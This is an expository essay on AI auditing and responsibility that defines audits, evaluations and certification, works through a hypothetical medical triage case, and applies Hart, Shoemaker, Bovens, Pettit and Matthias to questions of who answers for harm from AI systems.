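# Responsibility and Oversight in AI Auditing: Who Should Audit, and Who Answers for the Result

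## What an AI audit is and who takes part in one

An AI audit is a structured check of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, done so that other people can rely on the conclusion. Those people, such as a hospital choosing software, an insurer setting a premium or a regulator with a small staff, usually can't do the check themselves. AI auditing is modelled on financial auditing, in which an outside accountant examines a company's books and investors rely on the accountant's opinion. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, trace the study of AI auditing to a 2014 article. Much of the early work dealt with narrow tools, such as software that screens job applicants. Attention has since widened to include frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the few companies that build them.

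Audits affect questions of responsibility because they put a second organisation between a system's developer and the people who depend on it. If a system that passed an audit later harms someone, the developer can cite the auditor's report, the auditor can cite the limits of the assignment, and the buyer can cite both. Deciding who is right first requires some care in defining terms.

### Audits and neighbouring kinds of check

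In policy debates, people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance", "impact assessment" and "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) interchangeably, as Bogen (2025) observes in *Assessing AI*. This imprecision makes claims about testing hard to interpret. For example, a company that red-teams to discover unforeseen harms needs a broad group of testers who are free to choose their own methods, while a company that wants to know whether one safeguard works may do better with specialists and a fixed protocol. Someone who reads only that the company red-teamed its system cannot tell which kind of testing it did.

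The quality-management standard ISO 9000:2015 defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging how far something meets the audit criteria (quoted in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit*). In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say an auditor can verify a company's claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, or measure the company's systems and practices against an outside standard. They want auditors to do both, because a company might claim only that it thought about safety before release, which would not be worth verifying.

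An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model several hundred hacking tasks and count how many it completes. The result is a fact about the model. An auditor judges whether that fact, together with others, justifies calling the system safe enough for some purpose. Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes much the same distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence, and finds it odd that widely cited papers on AI auditing, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, do not separate the two. By this distinction, METR, a non-profit that studies frontier models, generates facts when it tests models for dangerous capabilities, and it analysed evidence when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on sabotage risk.

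The same auditor can both run the tests and judge them. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), who work at the audit firm BABL AI, distinguish between direct assessment, in which the auditor runs the tests, and indirect verification, in which the company runs them and the auditor judges their quality. Their own procedure uses indirect verification, partly because auditors who run the tests themselves may not be detached enough to criticise them. They concede that direct testing may guard better against rubber-stamping. Guarding against rubber-stamping seems more important when the developer has a lot to gain or lose from the result.

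Researchers also disagree about what an audit should produce. Lam and colleagues hold that it must reach a determination others can act on, such as pass or fail, whereas a risk assessment produces something open-ended, such as a ranked list of possible harms. Mökander and colleagues define audits more broadly, counting open-ended "risk audits" alongside "compliance audits". They argue that compliance checks alone are unlikely to give adequate assurance about large language models, because standards were still missing and the same model serves so many purposes. The two views can both be right, since readers need criteria to interpret a favourable conclusion, and that conclusion means little if the criteria are poor. For example, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, writes in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that the scope of New York City's 2021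 law on audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

An audit may end with a certification, but an auditor can also finish the work without issuing one. Gaia-X, a European data-infrastructure project, defines certification in its entry *Certification*, following ISO/IEC 17000:2020, as a third party's attestation that something meets specified requirements. The attestation conveys assurance but does not, "of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees", according to a note in the same standard that Gaia-X reproduces in *Attestation*. A buyer who sees only the certificate may learn little about what the auditor examined.

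Inspections are harder to distinguish from audits. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes a regulatory inspection as a check, typically by regulators and auditors, of whether a system complies with the rules of the place where it operates. Lam and colleagues count the US Food and Drug Administration's inspections as external audits, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists "regulatory inspection and certification" as one of five types of audit. The useful difference is legal power, since a public inspector can often demand entry and begin enforcement, while a private auditor ordinarily works within the terms of an engagement.

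An incident investigation works backward from a harm to its causes, so nobody can set all its criteria in advance. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) recounts that analysts blamed the crashes partly on control software that went into service without adequate review and partly on pilots' lack of training in countering its errors. An auditor who examined only the software would not have found the gap in training.

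### Who audits, and what they audit

In a first-party audit, an organisation checks itself. Under the ISO definition, a second-party audit is done by someone with an interest in the organisation, typically a customer, and a third-party audit is done by an independent outside body, such as a certifier or a government agency. Writers on AI often classify auditors by their contractual relationship to the audited company instead. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, counts contractors as second-party auditors and only people with no such relationship as third parties.

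Two outside researchers examined the code of pymetrics, a company that screens job candidates, and tested it on deliberately biased data. They worked as contractors for the company, which marketed the published study as a "third-party audit". Many members of the research community objected in an open letter that the company had funded the study and that several of its employees were co-authors.

Almost everyone who sees a frontier AI developer's unpublished records would fail the contract test, because developers grant that access mostly through individually negotiated contracts. People who pass the test often have to work from the outside, as ProPublica's reporters did when they showed that a risk score for criminal defendants falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white ones. Lam and colleagues value work done without adequate access for exposing faults,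 but they do not class it as an audit in the conventional sense. It is clearer to call any auditor outside both the developer and its customers a third party, and to treat independence as a separate matter of degree. Bogen judges independence by who controls which systems an auditor may examine, which questions the auditor may ask and which findings become public.

Audits differ in what they examine as well as in who conducts them. Mökander and colleagues separate three layers. A governance audit examines the company, including how it develops software, who may stop a release, and what incentives its staff face. A model audit examines a trained model before release, including its training data, its limits, and its performance on tests. An application audit examines a product built on the model, in the setting where people use it. Findings at one layer inform audits at the others. If a model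 auditor reports that a model is unreliable on some kind of medical question, an application auditor should closely examine any clinical product that depends on it.

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing frontier developers as whole organisations. They warn of "abstraction error", which means examining one component and drawing a conclusion about the entire system or company. For example, a test of a developer's public products would miss the risk from a dangerous model that the developer may use internally but never sell. Their proposal excludes companies that only deploy other firms' systems, on the ground that developers control the basic capabilities, but they accept that somebody must also assess particular deployments in high-risk settings.

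Auditing the full system gets little attention. Davis and colleagues cite a finding that more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. They screened 4,259 documents for audits that deal with how the parts of an AI system fit with each other and with their surroundings, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed a method rather than applying an existing one. They searched in late 2024, so practice may have changed somewhat since then.

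### The parties and the audit triangle

The developer builds and trains the system. The deployer puts it to use, and may be the same company as the developer. The auditor checks the developer, the deployer, or both. A regulator is a public authority that makes or enforces the rules. Affected people live with the effects of the system, often without having chosen it or knowing it is in use.

Every audit involves three parties: one is examined, another does the examining, and a third relies on the examiner's conclusions. *Three-party relationship*, a guide from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, calls them the responsible party, the practitioner and the users. According to ICAEW's *The five elements*, an engagement qualifies as assurance only if it has at least one intended user besides the responsible party. By that test, if a developer hires experts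 to review a model solely for its own engineers, the review is advice rather than assurance, however good it is.

Either the responsible party or the users may hire the practitioner, who agrees the scope with whoever hires them. The party under examination can therefore help decide what the examination covers. ICAEW also sees a risk in publishing the report, because it can reach readers who took no part in the engagement and do not fully understand its purpose. Brundage and colleagues borrow the term "expectations gap" for a related problem, the public's belief that audits guarantee more than the auditor's mandate covers. To address it, they propose that reports state their scope, level of assurance and reasoning, and the conditions under which the conclusion holds.

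The triangle fits AI imperfectly in its account of users. ICAEW describes users as the parties whom the responsible party's activities affect. With a medical AI system, the hospital and the regulator may get the report, while the patients bear the risk and will probably never see it. Patients rely on the auditor only through these readers, who may not have read the report carefully. The readers often cannot retrace the auditor's steps, because the evidence may include trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. They have to trust the auditor's judgement, but that trust does not enable them to hold the auditor or the developer to account.

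Oversight of AI can be human or institutional. Human oversight is a person's supervision of a system's particular outputs, with the power to intervene, as when a nurse reads the software's recommendation and overrules it. Institutional oversight is an organisation's supervision of whether and how anyone builds or uses the system, as when a hospital board decides which wards may have the software. Audits are part of institutional oversight, although an auditor may ask whether the nurse has the time and training to disagree with the software. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) shows that the European Commission's expert group on AI made the same distinction in its 2019 guidelines, which list "human agency and oversight" as one requirement and accountability, which includes auditability, as another.

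Until recently, frontier developers could mostly choose whether to invite outside testers. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that developers could also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that drew on non-public information. During 2026, the first US state laws on independent audits of frontier developers began to replace that discretion with legal rules. But auditing methods have not kept pace, and in September 2026 Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit entails.

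### The triage case

In a hypothetical case involving all the parties, a developer sells a medical triage assistant, software that uses a patient's symptoms to recommend how urgently they need care. The developer hires an outside firm to audit the assistant, but only for adult patients. The auditor tests it on 2,000 adult cases, finds no dangerous errors, and notes in an appendix that the audit covered only adults. The regulator files the report without reading it. A hospital uses the assistant for children, and a child is harmed.

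Everything in the auditor's report may be true. If the 2,000 cases were a random sample of the adults the assistant will meet, and *p* is the true rate of dangerous errors, the chance of seeing none in the sample is (1 − *p*)^2000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.0015. The clean result would then be good evidence that the assistant makes a dangerous error in fewer than about one in 670 adult cases. It supports no figure for children, because the auditor tested none and illness can look different in a child.

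The warning was in an appendix, and the hospital still used the assistant on children, whom the audit had left out. Who should have checked the assistant for use on children: the developer that set the limit, the auditor that accepted it, the regulator, or the hospital? How thorough did that check have to be before anyone could rely on it? Who has to answer for the harm to the child?

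## What it is for a person or an institution to be responsible

Who has to answer for the harm to the child depends on what "responsible" means. The word has several meanings, and a party can be responsible in one sense but not in others. The hospital may have helped cause the harm without deserving blame for it. The developer may owe the family money even if none of its staff did anything wrong. Most writers who sort these meanings begin with the English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished four of them in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968).

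### Hart's four senses

Hart introduced the senses of responsibility through a story about a drunken sea captain. *Hart on Responsibility*, a critical study of his classification, starts from this story. As captain, the man was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He spent the voyage drunk and was responsible for losing the ship, though he said the storms were responsible. Doctors thought him responsible for his actions, meaning that he was sane. A court then found him criminally responsible for his negligence.

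The captain's duty to the people aboard is a role responsibility, meaning a duty that comes with a position or task. He owed it before anything went wrong. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, adapt Hart's scheme to AI and divide such duties into assigned tasks, moral duties and legal duties. By their criteria, whoever assigns a duty should state it clearly and fit it to the setting, and the person who takes it on should have the ability and support to carry it out and no conflicting duties. In the triage case, the developer had to say what the assistant was for, and the auditor had to test it properly on adults. Nobody had clearly taken on the job of checking it for children, so by the criterion that duties be stated clearly, something had gone wrong before the child arrived at the hospital.

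Causal responsibility means being a cause of something, so a storm or a piece of software can be causally responsible, as a captain can. Porter and colleagues recommend a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The test identifies causes without ranking them. The hospital's decision to use the assistant for children is clearly a cause under this test. The auditor's report is a cause if the hospital relied on it in making that decision. The regulator's failure to read the report is a cause only if reading it would have led the regulator to do something useful, such as warn the hospital, in time to protect the child.

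Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand, reason about and control one's conduct. *Responsibility without consciousness* (Lacey, 2015) traces back at least to Aristotle the idea that people answer for their actions only if they can grasp the relevant considerations and direct their own behaviour. The hospital's doctors and managers plainly have this capacity. On Porter and colleagues' view, the triage assistant lacks it because AI systems are non-voluntary actors, which cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. They conclude that such a system can have tasks but no moral duties. The assistant cannot be liable either, since no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons. It was one cause of the harm, but people who blame "the algorithm" still have to decide which people or organisations were at fault.

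In law, liability responsibility is a duty to pay or undergo punishment. Hart treated moral responsibility for a harm as a parallel kind of liability, a liability to blame. In common-law countries, someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. If the family sued the auditor, it could have trouble showing that the harm was within scope, because the auditor had undertaken to examine only adult cases. Other kinds of liability don't require the payer to be at fault. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, and a manufacturer for a defective product that it made with care, so the developer might be liable even if it was not at fault.

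Some senses of responsibility depend on others. According to Porter and colleagues, nobody is liable or blameworthy for a harm they did not help cause, but helping to cause it is not enough for either. (An employer who pays for an employee's mistake is an awkward case for this rule.) NHS England, which runs the health service there, has advised people who investigate patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause", because readers associate it strongly with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overstated once people distinguish cause from blame. They seem right, since an investigator who cannot name causes will find it hard to recommend anything.

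Role responsibility concerns what someone should do from now on, whereas causal and liability responsibility concern something that has already happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these prospective and retrospective responsibility. People who design audits mostly think about prospective responsibility and people who sue mostly think about retrospective responsibility, but whether someone is to blame usually depends on what they were supposed to do. A court can hardly fault the hospital for not testing the assistant on children unless somebody at the hospital ought to have done so. If nobody assigned the duty beforehand, the court has to work out what a reasonable hospital would have done.

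### What blame responds to

Later philosophers divided moral responsibility more finely than Hart had. In a 1996 paper, Gary Watson distinguished two "faces" of it. Levy's *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy* explains that an action is attributable to a person if it expresses who they are and what they value, and that the person is accountable for it if others can fairly impose sanctions on them as a result. An action can meet the first condition without fully meeting the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone whose wretched circumstances made it overwhelmingly hard to develop respect for other people. Their bad conduct may express their values, yet it seems unfair to blame them fully.

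Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argued for a third conception of responsibility, answerability. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, we assess a person's character for attributability, judgement for answerability, and regard for others for accountability. Suppose a hospital manager approved the triage assistant for children. If she approves everything without reading it, her approval reflects something about her character. If she read the audit and believed that the adult results would apply to children, she has a judgement to defend. If she suspected that they wouldn't and didn't much care, the child's parents have good grounds for resentment.

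Smith (2012), in a reply to Shoemaker, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. For Smith, to be responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it, and what Shoemaker calls accountability is just answerability in cases where someone has violated an obligation to others. Much of the dispute is about examples, such as Shoemaker's case of a serial killer's mother who judges her son worthless but cannot stop caring for him. Shoemaker thinks that her caring reflects on her, but that there is no point in asking her to justify it. Smith replies that she does have reasons, which lie in the life she shared with him, and that a woman who gave up her son at birth would presumably feel no such attachment. Smith admits to seeing no rational way to settle who is right about such cases.

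Audits can be designed without settling this question, because both philosophers treat the demand for reasons as central, and an audit can help meet that demand. An auditor can record who approved a release, what evidence they had and what reasons they gave at the time. Judging a person's character, or how much resentment they deserve, is much harder.

The philosophers Watson and Shoemaker use "accountability" to mean being open to blame, while political scientists use it for a relation in which one party has to explain itself to another. The political scientists' sense is more useful for audits, and "blameworthiness" can cover the philosophers' sense.

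### Control and knowledge

On most accounts, a person is blameworthy for a harm only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it. According to Porter and colleagues, the control condition requires that the person could in practice have chosen not to be a cause of the harm, for example because nobody was coercing them. The knowledge condition requires that they were not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion. If they had no reason to expect it, they caused it but may not be to blame.

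Knowledge and control both come in degrees, and in the triage case no party clearly had the most of both. The developer knew about the adults-only limit and could have made the software refuse younger patients. The auditor also knew, but it controlled only its report, where it could have put the warning on the first page. The hospital had the most control over which patients the assistant assessed, and it could have learned of the limit by reading the report to the end. A nurse at the admissions desk may have known nothing about the limit and had little say in which software to use. The regulator had the report in its files. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have found out, so if the regulator's job includes reading audit reports, not having read this one doesn't excuse it.

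Philosophers disagree about whether control requires that the person could have done otherwise. In an example by Harry Frankfurt, Jones decides to do something for reasons of his own. Unknown to him, Black stands ready to make him do it if he wavers. Jones never wavers, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have done otherwise, yet he seems responsible. Critics ask how Black could know what Jones was about to do. If earlier events had already determined Jones's choice, then people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If they had not determined it, he may have had an alternative.

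Suppose a junior auditor willingly moves the warning to the appendix because the client would like it there, and her manager would have ordered her to move it if she had hesitated. She could hardly defend herself by citing an order that nobody gave. Frankfurt's example suggests that this is because her responsibility depends on the reason she actually acted on.

A more radical group of philosophers, the attributionists, deny that blame requires control. Smith, an attributionist, holds that people are responsible for much of what they fail to notice, because what we notice tends to reflect what we think matters. On this view, the parents can criticise an official who never thought of opening the audit report, even though the official did not decide to ignore it. Critics object that this comes too close to merely thinking badly of someone. The dispute matters for auditing because many failures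 of oversight are omissions that nobody decided on. It is less pressing when role responsibility is clear, since an official who had a duty to read the report and the time to do so had control over whether to read it.

Another, older view is that we should blame people when doing so does some good. Moritz Schlick argued in 1930 that asking who is responsible is only asking whom to punish or reward so that punishment and reward achieve their purpose. R. Jay Wallace objected that this leaves out the attitudes involved in blame, which concern a particular person and what they did. The view can also imply that we should treat someone as blameworthy when everyone knows they are innocent. More recently, Manuel Vargas has defended a milder version, in which the practice of holding people responsible is justified as a whole because it helps them become better moral agents.

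Reasoning from consequences seems less troubling when the target is a company and the response is a fine. If a rule makes the developer pay for every harm from its product, whoever was at fault, the developer has a reason to prevent further harm. But a legislator who adopts such a rule for its effects should call it liability, because a payment under it doesn't show whether the developer acted badly.

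### Accountability to a forum

A person can deserve blame even if nobody is in a position to question them, but accountability in the political scientists' sense requires someone who is. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the institutions of the European Union, Bovens defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, a professional body or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required landholders to render a count of what they possessed, and Bovens remarks that the relation has since reversed, with rulers now giving accounts to citizens.

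The relation has three stages. The actor informs the forum about what it did and why. The two then debate, and the forum can question whether the information is adequate or the conduct was legitimate. Finally, the forum approves or condemns the conduct. Bovens includes possible consequences in the definition because without them the actor is only volunteering information. Consequences other than legal penalties count, such as a minister having to resign or an official's career collapsing after bad publicity. Someone other than the forum can also impose them. Many public audit offices can expose waste and suggest improvements but cannot enforce them, so they leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister in charge.

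An audit contributes to the informing stage. A competent outside report gives a regulator better grounds for believing or doubting a developer's own description of its testing. The regulator can use the report to decide what to ask, and can call the auditor to explain it, but still has to do the questioning.

It is less clear whether an auditor also judges. An auditor decides whether the evidence meets the criteria, which is a judgement in the ordinary sense. In the triage case, the auditor could conclude that the assistant was safe enough for adults, but that would not show that the developer acted acceptably in selling it to a hospital that treats children, and the auditor had no power to act on that question. Bovens does list auditors and inspectors among the forums to which public bodies give account, and a government department may have a legal duty to explain itself to a national audit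 office. A private auditor is in a weaker position, because the developer can hire someone else next year. The auditor's conclusion is evidence that another forum can use to judge the developer.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) takes a somewhat more generous view of audits. Kun divides accountability for AI into a chain of steps: giving the system a task, a request for explanation, a response, debate, judgement, sanction, and an update of the system. He then matches these steps to seven stages of auditing that other researchers had identified. Analysing a system's performance falls under debate and judgement, and communicating the results and campaigning on them fall under sanction. Yet Kun also writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability."

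Publicity could be counted as a sanction because bad findings can drive customers away, and Bovens accepts that a damaged reputation is a consequence. But it works only if readers can act on the findings, and parents who bring a sick child to an emergency department do not choose the triage software. A confidential audit brings no publicity at all. So it seems safer to say that an audit provides information, and that someone else must judge and, if necessary, impose a sanction. In the triage case, the process stopped when the information reached the regulator, who asked no questions, and the developer never had to explain why it sold the assistant to that hospital.

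Accountability concerns past conduct, and even before a product goes on sale, when many audits take place, a forum can ask how the developer trained and tested the system and what it decided to disclose. Bovens also points out that actors who expect a bad judgement tend to adjust their behaviour in advance. A developer that expected the regulator to read the appendix might well have dealt with the children's ward before the sale.

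Bovens leaves open who should belong to the forum. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) combines his account with the moral one to narrow the choice. People who caused harm through faulty action may have to explain themselves, and people who suffered it, or their representatives, should be among those who can demand the explanation. On this view, the child's parents should be able to question the hospital and the developer. Adding forums creates what Bovens calls the problem of "many eyes", since each forum wants different information and applies different criteria. After the harm to the child, a court would look at the hospital's legal duties and a medical tribunal at the doctors' professional conduct, and they could reach different conclusions about the same events.

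### Whether an institution can be responsible

Nearly all the parties in these examples are organisations. The law has little difficulty holding them responsible, because it treats companies as legal persons, which can have duties and pay damages. Whether an organisation can be morally responsible is a harder question. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility*, some philosophers hold that only individual human beings can be morally responsible, while others hold that a group such as a corporation can be responsible as a group, independently of its members.

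Philip Pettit defended the second position in "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007). *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva 2024) retells one of his cases, in which a ferry sank in the English Channel on 6 March 1987 and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company running the ferry was extremely sloppy in its checks and management. But the courts did not identify any individual seriously enough at fault to deserve a penalty that seemed to match the disaster. Pettit calls this shortfall a deficit in the moral "accounting books", and others call it a responsibility gap. He proposes holding the company itself responsible, provided it is the kind of thing that can be responsible.

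Pettit sets three conditions for responsibility, which he and Christian List restated in *Group Agency* (2011). The agent must face a choice that matters morally, in which it could do something good or bad, right or wrong. It must have the understanding and access to evidence to judge the options. And it must have the control to choose between them based on that judgement. The same conditions apply to human beings and groups, and they do not require a body or feelings.

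Pettit uses an example to answer sceptics who say that a group's "judgement" is only shorthand for the judgements of its members. In the example, a committee of three has to decide whether to cut pay to finance safety measures. The same pattern could occur in the triage developer's release committee. Suppose that committee has agreed to release the assistant if and only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions.

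| | Are the tests sound? | Are errors rare enough? | Are the warnings clear? | Should we release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Committee | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each of the three members thinks the assistant fails a different requirement, so all three would vote against release if asked directly. But each requirement gets two votes out of three, so under its own rule the committee releases the assistant. The committee's judgement therefore depends on its procedure as well as on what its members think, and nobody could work it out just by asking each member whether to release. If the assistant then harms someone, all three can truthfully say they thought it was not ready.

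The sceptic can fairly reply that the members chose the procedure and could have changed it. That may make them responsible for having a bad procedure, but it doesn't show that any of them judged the assistant ready for release, the judgement that led to the harm.

Control raises a similar puzzle, because whatever a company does, some employee does it. Pettit compares the company to boiling water in a closed flask. When the flask cracks, one particular molecule breaks the glass, but the boiling had made it almost certain that some molecule would. In the same way, a company's rules and incentives can make it almost certain that somebody will ship the software on Friday, while the employee who ships it still controls their act. The company and the employee can therefore both have control, without either taking it from the other.

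A developer with a working release process meets all three conditions. Its choice to sell a system can injure people, it employs staff who gather and weigh evidence, and it can cancel the sale. An audit firm also meets them, but for a smaller set of choices. It decides whether to accept a narrow assignment, how thoroughly to investigate and what to write. If the contract keeps evidence from the firm, it is less able to judge the system, and it should say so or decline the work. The firm does not control the release, so it is responsible for its opinion and for what people could foreseeably do in reliance on it, but not for everything the developer does next.

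How far a regulator is responsible depends on its powers and its staff. It chooses which reports to read and whom to question, and it is responsible for those choices. If the law lets it receive reports but not restrict a product, it does not control whether the product stays on sale, and the legislature that wrote the law has to answer for that limit. A regulator with three employees and four hundred reports formally meets the judgement condition but may fail it in practice.

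Suppose that one firm collected the patient records for the triage assistant, another labelled them, a third adapted a general-purpose model and a fourth installed the product at the hospital, each under a separate contract with its neighbour. Each firm may meet Pettit's conditions, but the chain of firms does not, because it has no meeting, procedure or officer through which it could form a view about whether the product is safe for children, and no way to act on such a view. The outcome is morally important, yet the chain as a whole faces no choice about it. Each firm remains responsible for its own part, but no one is responsible for the whole unless one of the firms takes charge, or a law or contract puts one in charge, before the product reaches the hospital.

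### Companies, the people in them and the named signatory

Manuel Velasquez is the best-known opponent of corporate moral responsibility. In a student thesis, Jacobsen summarises Velasquez's view as being that talk of an incorporated group is only a metaphorical way of referring to a group of people. Velasquez argued that responsibility belongs to whoever both forms an intention and carries it out, and that in a company only people do either. He also worried about who bears the punishment. A fine on the ferry company costs shareholders and perhaps junior staff, while the managers who tolerated its poor checks may have left.

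Dennis Thompson reached a related conclusion about governments in 1980, in the paper that made the "problem of many hands" well known. When many officials contribute to a decision, he wrote, it is "difficult even in principle" to say who is morally responsible (quoted in Da Silva). He argued that individual officials can still be responsible, not only the government as a whole. On his account, an official is personally responsible if something they did or failed to do contributed to the outcome, and they acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. These are roughly the conditions of cause, knowledge and control, applied to each official individually.

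Porter and colleagues take a position in between. They treat institutions as moral agents, but only in a weak sense that reduces to the agency of their human members. They still find it useful to start with the institution when nobody yet knows who inside it made the decision.

Pettit can accept most of what Thompson says, because a company's responsibility does not cancel anyone's personal responsibility. The company and the person are usually responsible for different things. If a manager at the developer deletes a colleague's warning about children, the manager is responsible for deleting it, and the company is responsible for a release process that let one person delete a warning. Disciplining the manager does not change that process, and if only the company is fined, the manager can do the same thing elsewhere.

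Pettit also gives two practical reasons for holding companies responsible. If companies could not be held responsible, people would have an incentive to organise themselves so that harm occurred without any individual being much at fault. Treating a group as responsible can also push it to develop the procedures it needs to be responsible, much as parents treat children as slightly more responsible than they yet are. The second reason is close to Vargas's justification of blame, and it seems a good reason to question a young AI company as if it had a proper release process even when it does not.

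Velasquez's objection still has some force against the idea that a company can deserve resentment, because it is hard to see how a company could care about a child, as opposed to having employees who do. Shoemaker's division offers one way to limit the objection, since an agent can be responsible in one of his senses and not in another. A company that can give reasons for a release may be answerable for it even if resentment towards the company makes little sense. That is probably enough for an audit regime, because it needs the developer to provide an explanation and, where the law provides for it, compensation.

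Bovens describes four strategies a forum can use to decide whom to ask for an explanation. It can hold the organisation responsible as a unit, which spares the forum from tracing each person's contribution. It can call the person at the top, who takes the blame in public and deals with subordinates privately. It can hold any member responsible for the whole, which Bovens thinks is rarely fair outside small bodies such as cabinets. Or it can judge each person by what that person contributed, which he considers morally the most adequate. This last strategy is also the most laborious, and it faces the problem of many hands.

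Requiring a named signatory for a safety claim or an audit report reduces that labour. The signature creates a role responsibility before any harm occurs and gives the forum someone to question afterwards. It also affects the knowledge condition, because signatories cannot easily plead ignorance of something they have certified that they reviewed. In the United States, for example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its financial reports and to state that they have reviewed them. Cooper and colleagues note that people who did not directly cause a harm, such as corporate officers, may still be designated as accountable because of their position or their ability to explain.

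However, signing for a release does not give a person control over it. A compliance officer who must sign by Thursday and cannot delay the release is mainly there to take the blame. By Porter and colleagues' criteria for role responsibility, the signatory would need the time, evidence and authority to refuse, and a bonus that did not depend on the release date. The company should also remain responsible, or it could treat the signatory as replaceable. If the hospital had required its medical director to sign for each group of patients that the assistant would assess, she would have had to look for evidence on children and would have found none.

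## Responsibility gaps and the problem of many hands

A signatory may read every document about a system and still not foresee what the system will do. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn will sometimes cause harm for which nobody can justly be blamed. Philosophers have since debated whether such gaps exist, and whether they differ from the older problem of assigning blame when many people each contributed a little. An audit could ease either problem by adding knowledge about the system, or worsen it by adding another party that might be at fault.

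### Matthias's argument

Matthias starts with ordinary machines. An operator who uses a machine as the manual describes is responsible for what happens, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine does something the manual does not describe. For example, someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the candle-maker is responsible if the candle explodes. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator by describing in the manual what to expect.

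Matthias thinks learning machines break this arrangement. His argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternative actions in light of them.
2. A learning machine changes the rules by which it acts while people are using it, in response to surroundings that its maker can neither predict nor control.
3. So for some of the machine's actions, neither the maker nor the operator has enough knowledge and control to be responsible.
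4. Nobody else has enough either, so nobody is responsible for those actions.
5. Society cannot reasonably give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do jobs like automated diagnosis. The gap will therefore remain until moral practice and the law change.

One of his examples is a lift in an office building that learns its passengers' traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best achievable, but it could not have predicted this wait. The lift learns by trial and error, so some errors are part of how it works and not a defect.

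The fourth step assumes that the lift itself is not responsible, and most writers accept this. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a 2025 book chapter, argues that blaming today's machines would be absurd because praise and punishment cannot affect them.

Matthias also describes how programmers gradually lose control. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect it and correct any mistake, but the designer of a neural network cannot read what the network has learned and can only run test cases and observe the output. If the network keeps learning after release, those tests go out of date. Auditors have the same problem because they rely on much the same tests.

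Two of his footnotes weaken the conclusion somewhat. In one, he allows that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without properly advertising its dangers, though he calls this "a different point". In the other, he accepts that a maker can predict behaviour statistically, but says this does not help settle who is responsible because a statistic does not guarantee against errors.

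### Many hands and other barriers

Responsibility gaps can arise even when no learning machine is involved. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, rejected the two usual answers to the problem of many hands: blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He proposed examining each official's excuses instead.

Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, adds that the size of the problem depends partly on how we describe the outcome. In 2010 an explosion on a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers and released nearly five million barrels of oil. It is hard to name anyone who caused the whole spill, but supervisors had ignored early warnings that key equipment might fail. Thompson also thinks ignorance is often a poor excuse, because competent officials should expect common kinds of fault even if they cannot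 foresee the particular act. By that standard, the triage developer had only to expect that a hospital might use the assistant on patients outside the tested group, even if it could not foresee this child's case.

Even so, Thompson accepts that after everyone has taken their share of blame, the harm may still exceed the total.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands as one of four barriers to accountability in a computerised society. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, updated all four for machine learning. The problem of many hands has become worse because developers often build on another company's pre-trained model, made by many people who may have had no particular use in mind. A bias can enter through the choice of data and grow when a different team selects the final model. Cooper and colleagues still regard tracing such harms as a solvable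 technical problem.

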